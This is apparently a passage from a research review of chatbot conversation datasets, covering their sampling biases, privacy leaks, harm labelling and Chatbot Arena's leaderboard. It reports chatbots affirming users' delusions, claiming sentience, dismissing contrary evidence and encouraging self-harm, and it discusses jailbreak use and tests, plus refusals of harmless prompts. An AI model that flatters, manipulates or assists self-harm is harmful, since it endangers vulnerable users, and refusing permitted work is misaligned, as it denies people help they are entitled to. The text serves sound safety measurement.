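A filter for repeated text can also remove real people's conversations. The second most common template asks for image descriptions to use in the picture generator Midjourney, and it is the only one of the top ten that does not occur in bursts after September 2024. Many jailbreaks (prompts meant to trick a model into breaking its rules) are exact copies of text that circulates online, so a safety researcher who deletes every repeated prompt will delete most of these attacks. Zhao and colleagues found one jailbreak, called Narotica, 3,903 times in the first release.

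Leaving templates in can lead to the opposite mistake. In Ma and colleagues' Australian conversations, the share classed as self-expression was generally below 10% until late 2024 but reached 60% in June 2025. They suggest people were turning to ChatGPT for more personal and reflective conversations. However, the category includes greetings, chitchat, games and role-play, and their method section describes no filter for templates. Greetings and chitchat averaged barely more than one exchange per conversation. Some of the apparent rise could therefore come from software sending messages to characters like Zexy, but checking this would require counting the templates among the Australian conversations.

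### Who is missing, and what free access inflates

WildChat's chatbots were hosted on Hugging Face, a site that most people who use an assistant have never visited. Zhao and colleagues expect that many of their users worked in IT. They also note that people shared links to the chatbots on several Reddit forums, whose members may be over-represented. WildChat does not record age, so researchers cannot check how many teenagers or older people it includes.

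People with their own ChatGPT account had less reason to use WildChat's plainer version, especially if they returned to the same assistant for months and expected it to remember their circumstances, which WildChat's chatbots could not do. Karnam and colleagues compared 300 regular WildChat users with 300 people who had donated their ChatGPT histories, all with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. The WildChat users averaged 2.6 exchanges per conversation, and the donors averaged 6.0. WildChat's shorter conversations offer fewer chances to see whether a model's safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on.

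Others would have stopped at the pop-up, because a person describing abuse by a partner, or an employee with a confidential contract, has good reason not to let strangers publish the conversation. Those who clicked OK may also have held back because they knew someone was recording them. But many people accept such notices without reading them, and WildChat does contain sensitive personal details. Nobody knows whether the promise of anonymity outweighs the warning about publication for someone in distress, so the low rate of self-harm flags is weak evidence of how common conversations about self-harm are on ChatGPT.

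WildChat probably overstates how common forbidden requests are. Users don't need an account, so they can't lose one for breaking the rules, and *Trust No Bot* (2024) warns that this way of collecting data may encourage sensitive or disallowed tasks. The Narotica jailbreak, which is designed to produce explicit stories, was used from only 211 IP addresses, an average of 18 times each. Free access probably encourages this kind of repetition.

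In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) classed 10% of the 573,453 English conversations in the full first release as sexually explicit. About nine in ten of these were also requests for fiction. The filter on the open version can reverse this bias toward sexual content. Among the low-activity users in Hicke and Tomlinson's comparison, pornographic content accounted for 0.4% of conversations in WildChat and 0.6% in Copilot.

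A few very active people also account for much of the fiction, with 2% of the users who requested it producing over 80% of the fiction conversations. One user asked for variations on the same time-travel romance in more than 30 conversations. Fiction made up 34% of all English conversations, but only 7.1% when Gupta and colleagues counted one conversation per user.

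## Shared links and donated chat histories

WildChat's users agreed to publication before they typed anything. Researchers can also collect conversations that people have already had with ordinary products such as ChatGPT, using links that users published to individual conversations or whole histories that volunteers donated.

People choose which conversations to share as links, so someone with a thousand ChatGPT conversations may publish only the funniest. Donated histories are selected by person instead. Few people volunteer, but those who do hand over nearly everything, including dull requests and questions they would never post in public.

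Suppose an assistant has a million conversations, and 2,000 of them (0.2%) are with people in crisis. If users publish one in 100 ordinary conversations but only one in 1,000 crisis conversations, the public collection will hold 9,980 ordinary conversations and two crisis conversations. Crisis conversations will make up about 0.02% of the collection, a tenth of their true share. If researchers instead collect whole histories, and people who have been in crisis are half as likely to donate as everyone else, that share rises to about 0.1%. The histories also show what each person asked in the weeks before and after the crisis conversation.

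Donated histories still have gaps, since they lack Temporary Chats and anything the person deleted before exporting.

### What people publish by link

ShareGPT is an early collection of ChatGPT conversations that people published through a browser extension. One version holds 94,145 conversations. Developers used ShareGPT to train some of the first open chatbots, including Vicuna. The large AI companies later built share buttons into their own products.

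For *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gathered 142,808 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude had shared between April 2023 and October 2025. They searched the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's store of saved web pages, for the address patterns these services use for shared chats. An automated browser then opened each page and copied the conversation. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* also reports that a researcher found many chats in the same archive.

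This method adds a second layer of selection, because it finds only pages that the archive saved. The archive is probably much more likely to have saved a chat whose link was posted on Reddit or X than one sent privately to a relative.

ShareChat's conversations average 4.6 exchanges, compared with 1.6 in the open version of the larger WildChat release. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of ShareChat's user messages, about half the rate in WildChat's first release, and 3.2% of its replies, about three fifths of the rate. Yan and colleagues attribute this to people sharing conversations they consider appropriate or valuable. However, WildChat's free, anonymous access probably attracted extra toxic requests, so the difference does not measure how much people leave out when they share.

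The Washington Post also used shared links for an analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations, published in November 2025. Its 2024 article used WildChat logs instead. Percentages from a collection of shared links describe what people shared, and would describe ChatGPT use in general only if users were equally likely to share every kind of conversation.

People tend to share what is "interesting, impressive, funny, or outrageous", according to the documentation of *sharetrawl*, a newer collection. This affects which model failures become public. Absurd answers make good posts, so they may be over-represented. A user who gets a plausible but wrong drug dose has no reason to share it, because they don't know it is wrong. If a model responds badly to someone describing abuse at home, the user may notice but still keep the conversation private.

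### Links that users did not know were public

Some users shared chats without meaning to make them public. Grok's share button created a web page for the conversation, which a user might want to send to a friend or email to themselves. xAI, Grok's developer, left these pages open to search engines without warning users. Nolan (2025) reported in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot* that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok chats, including medical and psychological questions and at least one password. Two users whom Forbes contacted had not known their chats were public.

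ChatGPT users had to opt in before search engines could find a shared conversation, and a notice told them what this meant. Google still indexed more than 4,500 conversations, some of them highly personal. OpenAI soon withdrew the option. In a statement quoted by Willison, its security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the option had given people too many opportunities to share things by accident.

In *Chatbot Confessions*, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026) looked for private data in 100,342 shared conversations from ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. They found disclosures that created a privacy risk in 8% of the conversations. The rate was 2.5 times as high in long conversations as in short ones, and 60% of the disclosures in longer conversations came in the last quarter of the conversation. Someone who shares a long conversation for its opening may have forgotten what they revealed near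 the end.

Chats published by accident make a collection less polished, because people hide less when they think a page is private. They also make selection bias harder to correct, because researchers usually can't tell them from chats posted deliberately. If a company changes its share button, the proportion of accidental posts changes too, so a later drop in sensitive topics could come from the new button rather than a change in what people ask.

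Some public chats may not reflect anyone's real question. According to Nolan, marketers have discussed scripting Grok chats that mention their products, hoping to influence Google's rankings.

### A collection that keeps harmful output

In September 2026, *sharetrawl* held 244,484 conversations from nine platforms. About 31% of the links came from ShareChat's list, and the maintainers found the rest through web archives, code repositories, forums and social media. Unlike the open version of WildChat, *sharetrawl* keeps toxic material, except anything that raises child-safety concerns, and its maintainers manually approve each access request.

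To label harm, the maintainers had a cheap model screen nearly every conversation and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8. The stronger model flagged 6.15% of conversations, most of which involved misinformation, while 783 involved self-harm. It also reviewed 2,000 conversations that the cheap model had rejected and flagged only one. This is good evidence that the first step misses few conversations the stronger model would flag, but nobody checked the stronger model's judgements against human labels.

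The overall rate depends heavily on which platforms' links are easy to find. Grok's rate was 10.4%, ChatGPT's 4.1% and Perplexity's 2.3%. Grok supplies a third of the conversations in *sharetrawl* but only a tenth of those in ShareChat. If *sharetrawl* had ShareChat's mix of platforms and each platform's rate stayed the same, the overall rate would fall from 6.15% to about 4.5%.

Safety researchers can therefore use the collection to find real examples of recent failures, but not to estimate how often any of the nine products fails. Some of the examples are from 2026, later than the conversations in WildChat's latest release.

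### InVivoGPT, whole histories from 300 people

Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, people can ask a company for the personal data it holds about them. Karnam and colleagues used this right to build InVivoGPT, the set of donated histories they compared with WildChat. They recruited the 300 donors through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies, and asked them to obtain and donate their ChatGPT histories. The donors, all established users, received $5 for their conversations, $2 for a survey and a few dollars more for optional files.

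The resulting dataset has 138,231 conversations with 825,672 exchanges, dating from December 2022 to January 2026. Half of the participants lived in the United States, and the rest in Germany, Italy, Spain and France. Men made up 61%. The largest age group was 25 to 34, at 44%. Four people were 65 or older, and nobody was under 18. About 30% paid for ChatGPT Plus.

Most of these conversations took place before the participants had heard of the study, so they had no reason to perform for researchers, which is an advantage over WildChat. The histories also cover an average of 714 days per person, long enough to see habits change.

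GPT-4o labelled the conversations. When Karnam and colleagues checked its labels against human labels on 50 conversations, its accuracy ranged from 70% for topics to 83% for human-like language in ChatGPT's replies. Formatting errors and GPT-4o's length limit excluded only about 250 conversations, but these included the longest ones, which matter most for studying whether safeguards keep working as a conversation goes on.

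**Health and mental health.** Health was the most common topic, at 10.1% of conversations, and mental health accounted for another 5.7%. Health's share was 33% higher in conversations with GPT-4o than in those with the older GPT-3.5, and mental health's share was 19% higher, while programming's share was half as large. These are relative differences, so 33% higher could mean 10% instead of 7.5%. Different people may have used each model, so some of the change could come from participants who started using ChatGPT later, much as newcomers changed the mix of use on Copilot.

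**Companionship.** GPT-4o also judged whether the user was treating ChatGPT as an adviser, an assistant or a companion. Companionship made up 14.2% of exchanges. The share of participants with at least one such exchange in a month rose from about 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025. The average participant's share of companion exchanges rose less, from 5.7% to 9.1%.

The first measure is very sensitive to labelling errors and to how much people use ChatGPT. If the grader wrongly labelled 1% of exchanges as companionship, someone with 100 exchanges in a month would have a 63% chance of being counted as a companion user by mistake. The label is also broad, since 43% of companion conversations were role-play and 24% concerned mental health. Companionship made up 35% of voice exchanges and 14% of exchanges in text and other formats.

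Participants revealed personal data in 35% of conversations. The proportion of participants who did so in a given month rose from 60–70% in the early period to more than 90%. They disclosed personal data in more than 35% of companion exchanges, compared with about 20% of other exchanges. More than half of mental health conversations contained personal data, but so did more than half of those about job searches and drafting emails, where people supply names and work histories for the task.

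The 35% is far above the 8% that Mollaeefar and colleagues found in shared links, but they used a narrower definition that left out political views and religion, for instance, so the figures are not directly comparable. There is a similar gap for health information, which made up about 3% of the private data in the shared links, whereas *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found personal health information in 21% of about 180,000 donated conversations. That study also used a broad definition, and often counted an age or occupation given as context for a health or fitness question. Both gaps are still in the direction one would expect if people avoid publishing their more personal conversations.

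**Following suggestions.** ChatGPT often ends a reply by asking a question or offering to do more. Participants followed these suggestions in 18.3% of exchanges and did not in 24.6%, while ChatGPT made no suggestion in the remaining 57.1%. They therefore followed about 43% of the suggestions they received. The share of conversations in which they followed at least one rose from about 11% before GPT-4o to almost 50% afterwards, partly because ChatGPT was making more suggestions.

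Karnam and colleagues worry that this weakens users' autonomy. But their measure also treats users as following the model's lead when they answer a request for information. If someone asks about a rash and ChatGPT asks how long they have had it, a reply of "three days" is counted, even though a careful doctor would ask the same question.

### Why 300 people can't reveal how common a rare behaviour is

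The rule of three doesn't apply to InVivoGPT's 825,672 exchanges because it requires independent observations, and someone who has confided in ChatGPT once is more likely to do so again than someone who hasn't. A behaviour missing from InVivoGPT may therefore be more common than the rule's upper limit of just under four exchanges per million.

A standard formula shows how much this matters:

effective sample size = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

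Here N is the total number of exchanges, m is the number per person, and ρ measures how alike one person's exchanges are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers') to 1 (identical). InVivoGPT has 825,672 exchanges from 300 people, or about 2,750 per person. If ρ is 0.1, they carry about as much information as 3,000 independent exchanges. Collecting more messages from the same people would barely help, because the effective sample size can't exceed the number of people divided by ρ, which is also 3,000.

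The formula also assumes that all participants contributed the same number of conversations, but they averaged 461 with a standard deviation of 531. As a result, when a behaviour varies mainly from person to person, a percentage pooled over all conversations is about as precise as one from 129 equally active people.

When only a few users show a behaviour, the number of people in the sample limits how well it can be measured. Suppose one user in 1,000 comes to believe that the chatbot is conscious and in danger. A random sample of 300 users has a 74% chance of including none of them. If the sample includes one, the estimate is one in 300, more than three times too high. If that person writes constantly, they could also account for a noticeable share of all the messages. If none of the 300 shows the behaviour, the upper bound is 1% of users, or eight million people on a service with 800 million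 users.

Even these figures depend on the sample being random. Karnam and colleagues say they aimed to uncover trends and emerging risks, not to produce exact population estimates. Their data are good evidence of the steep changes among established users.

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) uses a larger set of donated chats, with 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, countries that InVivoGPT does not cover. If no cases of a behavior were found among that many people, the upper bound on its prevalence would be about 0.24% of users. But these participants were also crowdworkers who agreed to share their histories for pay, and the study describes them as a convenience sample.

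### Who agrees to donate

Most people who get the chance to donate their chat histories don't do so. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) describes an earlier study in which 767 of 2,884 people (27%) completed the study and donated their ChatGPT histories. When researchers later invited those donors to a follow-up, just over half supplied the further records it needed.

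For *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and 237 of them later donated their chats. Donors reported lower well-being and more willingness to disclose personal things to chatbots than non-donors did. They were also more likely to be single and had used chatbots for longer. Donated chats from this group may therefore overstate how much users confide, though one might expect people with emotional or embarrassing histories to refuse to donate.

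The finding may not apply to ChatGPT, whose chat histories can contain an employer's documents or a child's medical results. Zhang and colleagues also let participants remove sensitive passages before uploading, which may have reassured people who would otherwise have refused. They adjusted for differences between donors and non-donors, but such an adjustment can't account for people who never answered the survey.

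### Logs from people who report harm

If a harm is too rare to appear among 300 volunteers, researchers can look for the people it has affected. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 19 people whose conversations with chatbots had reinforced delusions. Some answered a public call for people psychologically harmed by chatbots. Others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people emotionally harmed by AI.

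The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the model is known, it is mostly GPT-4o. A language model checked each message for 28 behaviours, such as a chatbot claiming to have feelings. In a test on 560 messages, its labels agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time. Because the subject was sensitive, two researchers read every message the model had marked as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 of the 81 marked as suicidal and 82 of the 133 marked as violent.

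Complete logs show the order of events. One person was writing a screenplay with the chatbot, grew attached to a character and had the chatbot play that character. The person developed romantic feelings after the chatbot wrote love letters. Another person showed the chatbot articles and friends' accounts that contradicted a belief about AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something secret.

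Moore and colleagues also looked for such sequences across all the logs. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message. The data can't show whether this is because romance keeps people talking or because people who are already deeply involved are more likely to become romantic.

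Chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56% of suicidal messages, but encouraged or assisted self-harm after 10%, or about seven messages. One participant died by suicide.

These percentages can't be used as failure rates for ChatGPT, because the researchers sought out people who had been harmed and dropped logs that showed no sign of delusions. The study also has no count of the wider group of users from which these 19 came, so its results are consistent with such spirals affecting a few hundred people or a few million.

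More than 70% of the chatbots' messages flattered or affirmed these users, but the study has no similar logs from people who came to no harm, so it can't show whether that rate is unusual. Percentages of messages also don't describe a typical participant, because one person wrote or received 31% of all the messages and three people account for 57%.

The logs are much better suited to testing models, which requires realistic cases but not an estimate of how common they are. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested newer models on 677 conversation histories from 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and found that the models still showed behaviours linked to the spirals. However, each history already contains an older chatbot's encouragement, so the test measures how a model handles a spiral that is under way. Neither a good nor a bad result shows whether the model would let a spiral develop in the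 first place.

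## Chatbot Arena, where people come to compare models

Many visitors to Chatbot Arena want to find out how good the models are, which affects what they type and which answers they prefer. By contrast, most people whose chats are in the shared and donated collections had opened a chatbot for help or company.

### How the site works

Chatbot Arena shows visitors answers from two unnamed models. A visitor can pick the better answer, declare a tie or mark both as bad, and the site then reveals the models' names. LMSYS, a group of researchers mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the site in spring 2023. Visitors did not have to pay or register, but they had to accept terms that allowed LMSYS to release their conversations.

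The site converts votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength π:

chance that model i beats model j = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

If one model is twice as strong as another, it should win two out of three votes between them, ignoring ties. The formula can also rank two models that were never compared directly, as long as other comparisons link them.

Since May 2025, visitors have been able to continue a conversation after voting. The site then shows the winning answer to two new models, so a long conversation may pass through many models. In the data LMArena (2025) released that summer, about 70% of votes were the first in their session, and the longest session had 118 votes.

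LMArena, the company that took over the site in 2025, renamed itself Arena in January 2026. That month, the press release *LMArena Raises $150 Million* reported that more than 5 million people used the site each month. By late June, Arena (2026) reported more than 10 million monthly users and a total of over 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. There is roughly one vote for every eight or nine conversations, so a dataset of votes leaves out most of what people type on the site.

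### What the data releases contain

| | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 2025 preference release |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April to August 2023 | 17 April to 25 July 2025 |
| Size | 1 million conversations | about 136,000 votes |
| Models | 25 | 53 |
| English | 78% of conversations | slightly over half |
| Votes included | no | yes |

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the first collection, which came from 210,479 IP addresses. The researchers tried to remove conversations that contained personal information, but kept unsafe ones for other researchers to study. The website also let people choose one model and chat only with it, and nearly half of the conversations are with Vicuna-13B, the default model. Much of the collection is therefore ordinary chat on a testing site rather than blind comparison.

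LMSYS-Chat-1M does not identify users, as Kireyev (2026) notes in *RAW*, so analysts can't limit the influence of one very busy visitor. WildChat's hashed IP addresses let them do this at least roughly. LMSYS-Chat-1M also has no votes. LMSYS had released votes for an earlier, separate set of 33,000 conversations, announced in *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023).

The 2025 release covers only text conversations in which someone voted. Hugging Face lists about 136,000 rows, which LMArena rounds up to 140,000. The main fields include a code for each session but none for each person. The company's 2026 release is a history of its leaderboards, with scores and ranks but no conversations, so it won't help anyone study newer users.

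Data from one period of the site may not represent another. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) trained a classifier to identify which collection an English conversation came from. They hid the models' replies and removed giveaways such as LMSYS's placeholders for names. The classifier distinguished LMSYS-Chat-1M from the 2025 release with 77.4% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. Its accuracy was similar, at 78.7%, when distinguishing LMSYS-Chat-1M from the first WildChat release.

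When Suh and Chang then matched the LMSYS and WildChat samples on topic, task, type of follow-up, number of turns and message length, accuracy fell only to 74.9%. Arena conversations reweighted to match the topics on another service will therefore still differ noticeably from that service's conversations.

### Prompts written as tests

Zheng and colleagues say that most of the site's users were "LLM hobbyists and researchers" trying out the latest models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), which analyses the English part of their data, calls the conversations "evaluation sessions".

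Zheng and colleagues used software to sort the user prompts from 100,000 English conversations into 20 topic clusters. Coding and software accounted for five clusters and most of the questions. Three clusters covered unsafe topics. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) lists sexual role-play and checks of factual consistency among the 20 topics. Two other clusters contained many near-identical prompts, which scripts may have submitted in bulk. Zheng and colleagues warn that the topic shares may not reflect real-world use. They also dropped prompts shorter than 32 characters or longer than 1,536, which would exclude short messages such as "I feel awful" and long ones such as a pasted letter.

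*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of prompts that suit a test better than daily life, such as puzzles, maths problems and asking how many r's are in "strawberry". In a sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions were about Star Trek and none mentioned Chaucer.

People also reuse their tests. Several of these researchers work at Cohere, an AI company with models on the site, and could see the prompts sent to those models. Among 197,217 single-turn conversations between November 2024 and April 2025, an average of 20% per month were duplicates or near-duplicates, reaching 26.5% in March. Of the prompts from December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Singh and colleagues counted duplicates in these raw requests because Arena was by then removing duplicates from the data it released, but LMSYS-Chat-1M still contains them.

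The site's features may influence who visits. Chinese prompts rose from 5–7% in 2023 to 16.4% in March 2024, when the site introduced a Chinese leaderboard, then fell to 6.2% by January 2025. In the 2025 release, about a third of prompts counted as hard. The share labelled as instruction following had dropped sharply, but LMArena attributes this largely to a stricter grader.

Long conversations are rare on Arena. About 86% of 57,477 Arena comparisons had only one user message (Pasch, *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, 2025). Conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M average two exchanges, compared with six among the regular ChatGPT users who donated their histories to InVivoGPT. Arena also limits prompts to 12,000 characters (roughly 2,000 English words), so users can't paste in a long contract.

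Personal conversations are probably rare too, though the evidence is indirect. Someone going through a divorce has little reason to confide in a site that brings in two new models after each vote and may publish the exchange. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 863 of the million LMSYS conversations for self-harm, but it can miss distress that people describe indirectly.

### Unsafe requests, often for sport

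The same tool flagged at least one message in 54,427 LMSYS conversations, or 5.4%. Of these, 62% had sexual content and 39% harassment, with some in both groups. Zheng and colleagues found many harmful conversations that the tool had missed, so they expect the real share to be higher.

The rate varied greatly from model to model. The percentages below come from their counts.

| Model | Conversations | With a flagged user message | With a flagged reply |
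|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| Vicuna-33B | 31,111 | 22.8% | 21.6% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 29,971 | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 7,304 | 5.0% | 1.5% |
| Claude 2 | 2,241 | 3.5% | 0.8% |

Most of the difference in flagged replies between Vicuna-33B and Vicuna-13B comes from the requests users sent. Counting only flagged replies makes Vicuna-33B look eight times as unsafe, but for every 100 conversations with a flagged user message, there were about 95 with a flagged reply from Vicuna-33B and 85 from Vicuna-13B.

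Zheng and colleagues classed 6,279 of the Vicuna-33B conversations as sexual. Visitors could choose their model, so people who wanted erotic stories may have picked one that would write them. The counts also include repeated prompts, and without user identifiers, nobody can tell whether thousands of people made these requests or a few people made them repeatedly.

These figures are therefore poor evidence of how many people want to cause harm. A visitor may ask both models how to build a bomb just to see which one refuses, and the prompt can look the same as a serious request. Suppose 5% of prompts on a testing site look dangerous, and one in 100 of those comes from someone who means harm. On an ordinary assistant, suppose 0.5% look dangerous and one in ten of those comes from someone who means harm. The testing site would appear to have ten times as much misuse, but on both, 0.05% of all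 prompts would come from people who mean harm.

People who attack models for fun may also use different methods from people with a real target. A hobbyist can paste in a famous jailbreak and leave after one reply, while someone planning a fraud might ask a series of harmless-looking questions over several days. If a developer tests only with Arena's attacks, a good result gives little assurance that the model would resist the second approach.

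The attacks are more useful for comparing models under identical conditions. Zheng and colleagues took the top five jailbreak attempts against each of ten models and ran these 50 conversations on several systems. The moderation tool flagged replies to 16% of the attacks for Llama-2-13B-chat, 34% for GPT-4 and 74% for Alpaca-13B, a model without safety training. All three models are now old, but the method still works because it doesn't depend on how often people attempt such attacks.

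### Refusals lose votes

Pasch studied 49,938 single-turn comparisons from Arena to see how people vote when a model refuses. He labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier to separate ethical refusals, such as declining to explain how to hack a computer, from technical ones, such as saying it has no access to today's gold price. The classifier agreed with his labels on 88% of the answers he had held back from training.

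| Type of answer | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

When the other model gave a normal answer, ethical refusals won only 4% of the time. The gap remained after Pasch adjusted for the two models, the length of their answers and how closely each answer matched the prompt.

Voters had good reason to reject some of these refusals. OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag 70% of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal, and many of those were harmless or only mildly dubious, such as requests for jokes or ways to cheat in a video game. But even when the tool did flag the prompt, ethical refusals won only 11% of votes. Longer refusals did better, so a cautious model can recover some votes by explaining the refusal or suggesting an alternative.

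The effect on a model's overall score depends on how often it refuses. If one of two equally good models declined 5% of prompts, its share of wins would fall from 36% to about 34.4% at Pasch's rates, which matters only if its rivals are close. If it declined half of a set of risky prompts, its share on that set would fall to 20%. A safety researcher who ranked models by votes on such a set would probably place the one that refuses more well below the other.

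A vote records only the preference of the person who asked, not the preferences of other people the answer could affect, such as an ex-partner whom the user wants help stalking. Pasch also cautions that Arena's users chose to take part and may not represent other users.

People also dislike refusals outside Arena. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants were less satisfied with refusals than with answers the model had made up. When refusals were infrequent, explaining them raised satisfaction, but participants were still more satisfied with made-up answers.

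Kireyev looked at what people did after a refusal instead of how they voted. He compared LMSYS and WildChat conversations in which the same model received nearly the same risky prompt but refused in some cases and answered in others. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, a refusal reduced the chance that the user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect, and in one of those the estimate was positive, apparently because users kept retrying. Users therefore do dislike refusals, but how much varies between groups, and Arena's figure may not apply elsewhere.

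In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used Arena votes to model competition between AI companies. They concluded that stricter refusals by proprietary models let weaker open models attract people with risky prompts, and that uniform moderation rules could increase market concentration. These conclusions apply to the wider market only if its users make risky requests about as often as Arena's visitors do and care as much about refusals.

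### Unequal sampling and private testing

Arena shows some models more often than others. Singh and colleagues found that individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while no model from Reka, a smaller company, appeared in more than 3.3%. Over the longer period they studied, Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data.

In its reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena said that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to improve the user experience. It also objected that the study had undercounted open models, which LMArena put at 40.9%. Much of this dispute is about definitions. Singh and colleagues gave 8.9% for fully open-source models and a separate 29.7% for models that have public weights but are not fully open source. The total, 38.6%, is close to LMArena's figure.

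Unequal sampling of models probably has little effect on the opening prompts in blind comparisons, because visitors write them before seeing any answers. It affects the replies and follow-up messages more. An overall failure rate for Arena conversations would give much more weight to a few large companies' models than to the rest.

Private testing also let companies publish only the score of their best version. Singh and colleagues identified 27 unreleased versions that Meta tested on the site in the month before it launched Llama 4. In a simulation, choosing the best of 10 to 20 versions raised the top score by 50 to 100 points. Two identical copies of a Cohere model also received different scores, 1,069 and 1,052.

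LMArena replied that any company may test several versions if the site has room, and that the two Cohere scores were within the margin of error. The Arena team argued in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the simulation depended on an arbitrary choice of how much scores vary. The team's own simulation used real Arena data and found that luck added about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrank as new votes arrived. LMArena promised to mark some scores as provisional until the released model had collected another 2,000 votes.

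This is a good answer to the charge that companies profit from lucky scores, but it does not settle whether they should choose models this way. Willison complained that the team's first replies on Twitter had skipped this question, even though the policy encourages companies to game the ranking. The later note says that benchmarks are partly meant to help companies choose their best model. But the version that Arena's visitors like best may not be best for other people.

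To test how far a model can adapt to Arena's prompts, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of Arena data. A language model then compared their answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult Arena prompts and chose the winners. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena supplied 70% of the training examples, while scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly. LMArena objects that a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge differs from the live site, so the result doesn't show how many places a company could gain on the leaderboard. It does show that a model can get much better at Arena-style prompts without improving on a general knowledge test.

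Choosing versions by Arena score could also affect safety. Pasch's results suggest that if two of a company's private versions were equally good except that one refused more often, the one that refused less would usually score higher, even if some of the extra refusals had protected someone.

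## Anthropic Insights, log analysis that reports only totals

Outsiders can read the conversations in Arena, WildChat and the shared and donated collections, but these come only from people who visited a particular site or agreed to share. A company's own logs cover everyone who uses its product. Some companies publish totals from their logs but keep the conversations private, so readers get figures about real users but can't check them.

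Anthropic produces such totals with Anthropic Insights, a system it called Clio until 2026. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) compared the system to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without showing who searched.

### How conversations become totals

The system works in seven steps:

1. It draws a random sample of conversations, usually from Claude.ai, the consumer version of Anthropic's assistant.
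2. Claude reads each conversation and answers a fixed set of questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions are to use at most two sentences and leave out names, places and other identifying details.
3. A second model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Answers with similar meanings get similar lists.
4. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into k clusters. It assigns each answer to the nearest of k centre points, moves each centre to the average of its answers, and repeats.
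5. The system drops any cluster below the aggregation threshold, which sets a minimum number of accounts and a minimum number of conversations.
6. Claude names and describes each remaining cluster. It sees 50 random answers from the cluster and 50 similar answers from outside it, so that it can tell what sets the cluster apart.
7. Claude checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that could identify a person or a small group.

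Claude also arranges the clusters into broader categories. Analysts see the names, descriptions and totals, but not the conversations. If a question has fixed answers, such as a rating from 1 to 5, the system skips the clustering and counts the answers. In 2024, a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

For their overview of Claude.ai, Tamkin and colleagues analysed one million conversations from a week in October 2024. Web and mobile app development made up more than 10% of them, and writing, research and education each made up 6–10%. The figures cover people on the free and Pro plans but exclude business customers.

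The sampling method affects what these percentages mean. In the overview, every conversation had the same chance of selection. For a comparison between languages, the researchers sampled Claude's replies instead and then counted each conversation once, so a conversation with 20 replies was up to 20 times as likely to enter the sample as one with a single reply. Long conversations would therefore have more weight in the language comparison than in the overview.

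### What the accuracy checks covered

To test the whole process, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. The system sorted 94% of them into the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing, and did about equally well in every language. On a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy was 84% across 18 topics. The researchers attribute part of the drop to Claude's tendency to avoid writing such material, which made the test conversations worse.

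Real conversations can be messier than artificial ones, so the researchers also checked the steps by hand. People read 200 Claude.ai conversations, half chosen at random and half flagged as potentially harmful, and judged 96% of Claude's summaries accurate. Most errors involved long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some requests. In a check of 5,904 cluster assignments, about 3% of conversations did not clearly belong in their cluster.

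These are good results for sorting conversations by topic, but it is harder to tell whether someone is desperate than whether they are asking about a job application. In its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), Anthropic warns against citing them to support results about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, which the 2024 paper did not validate.

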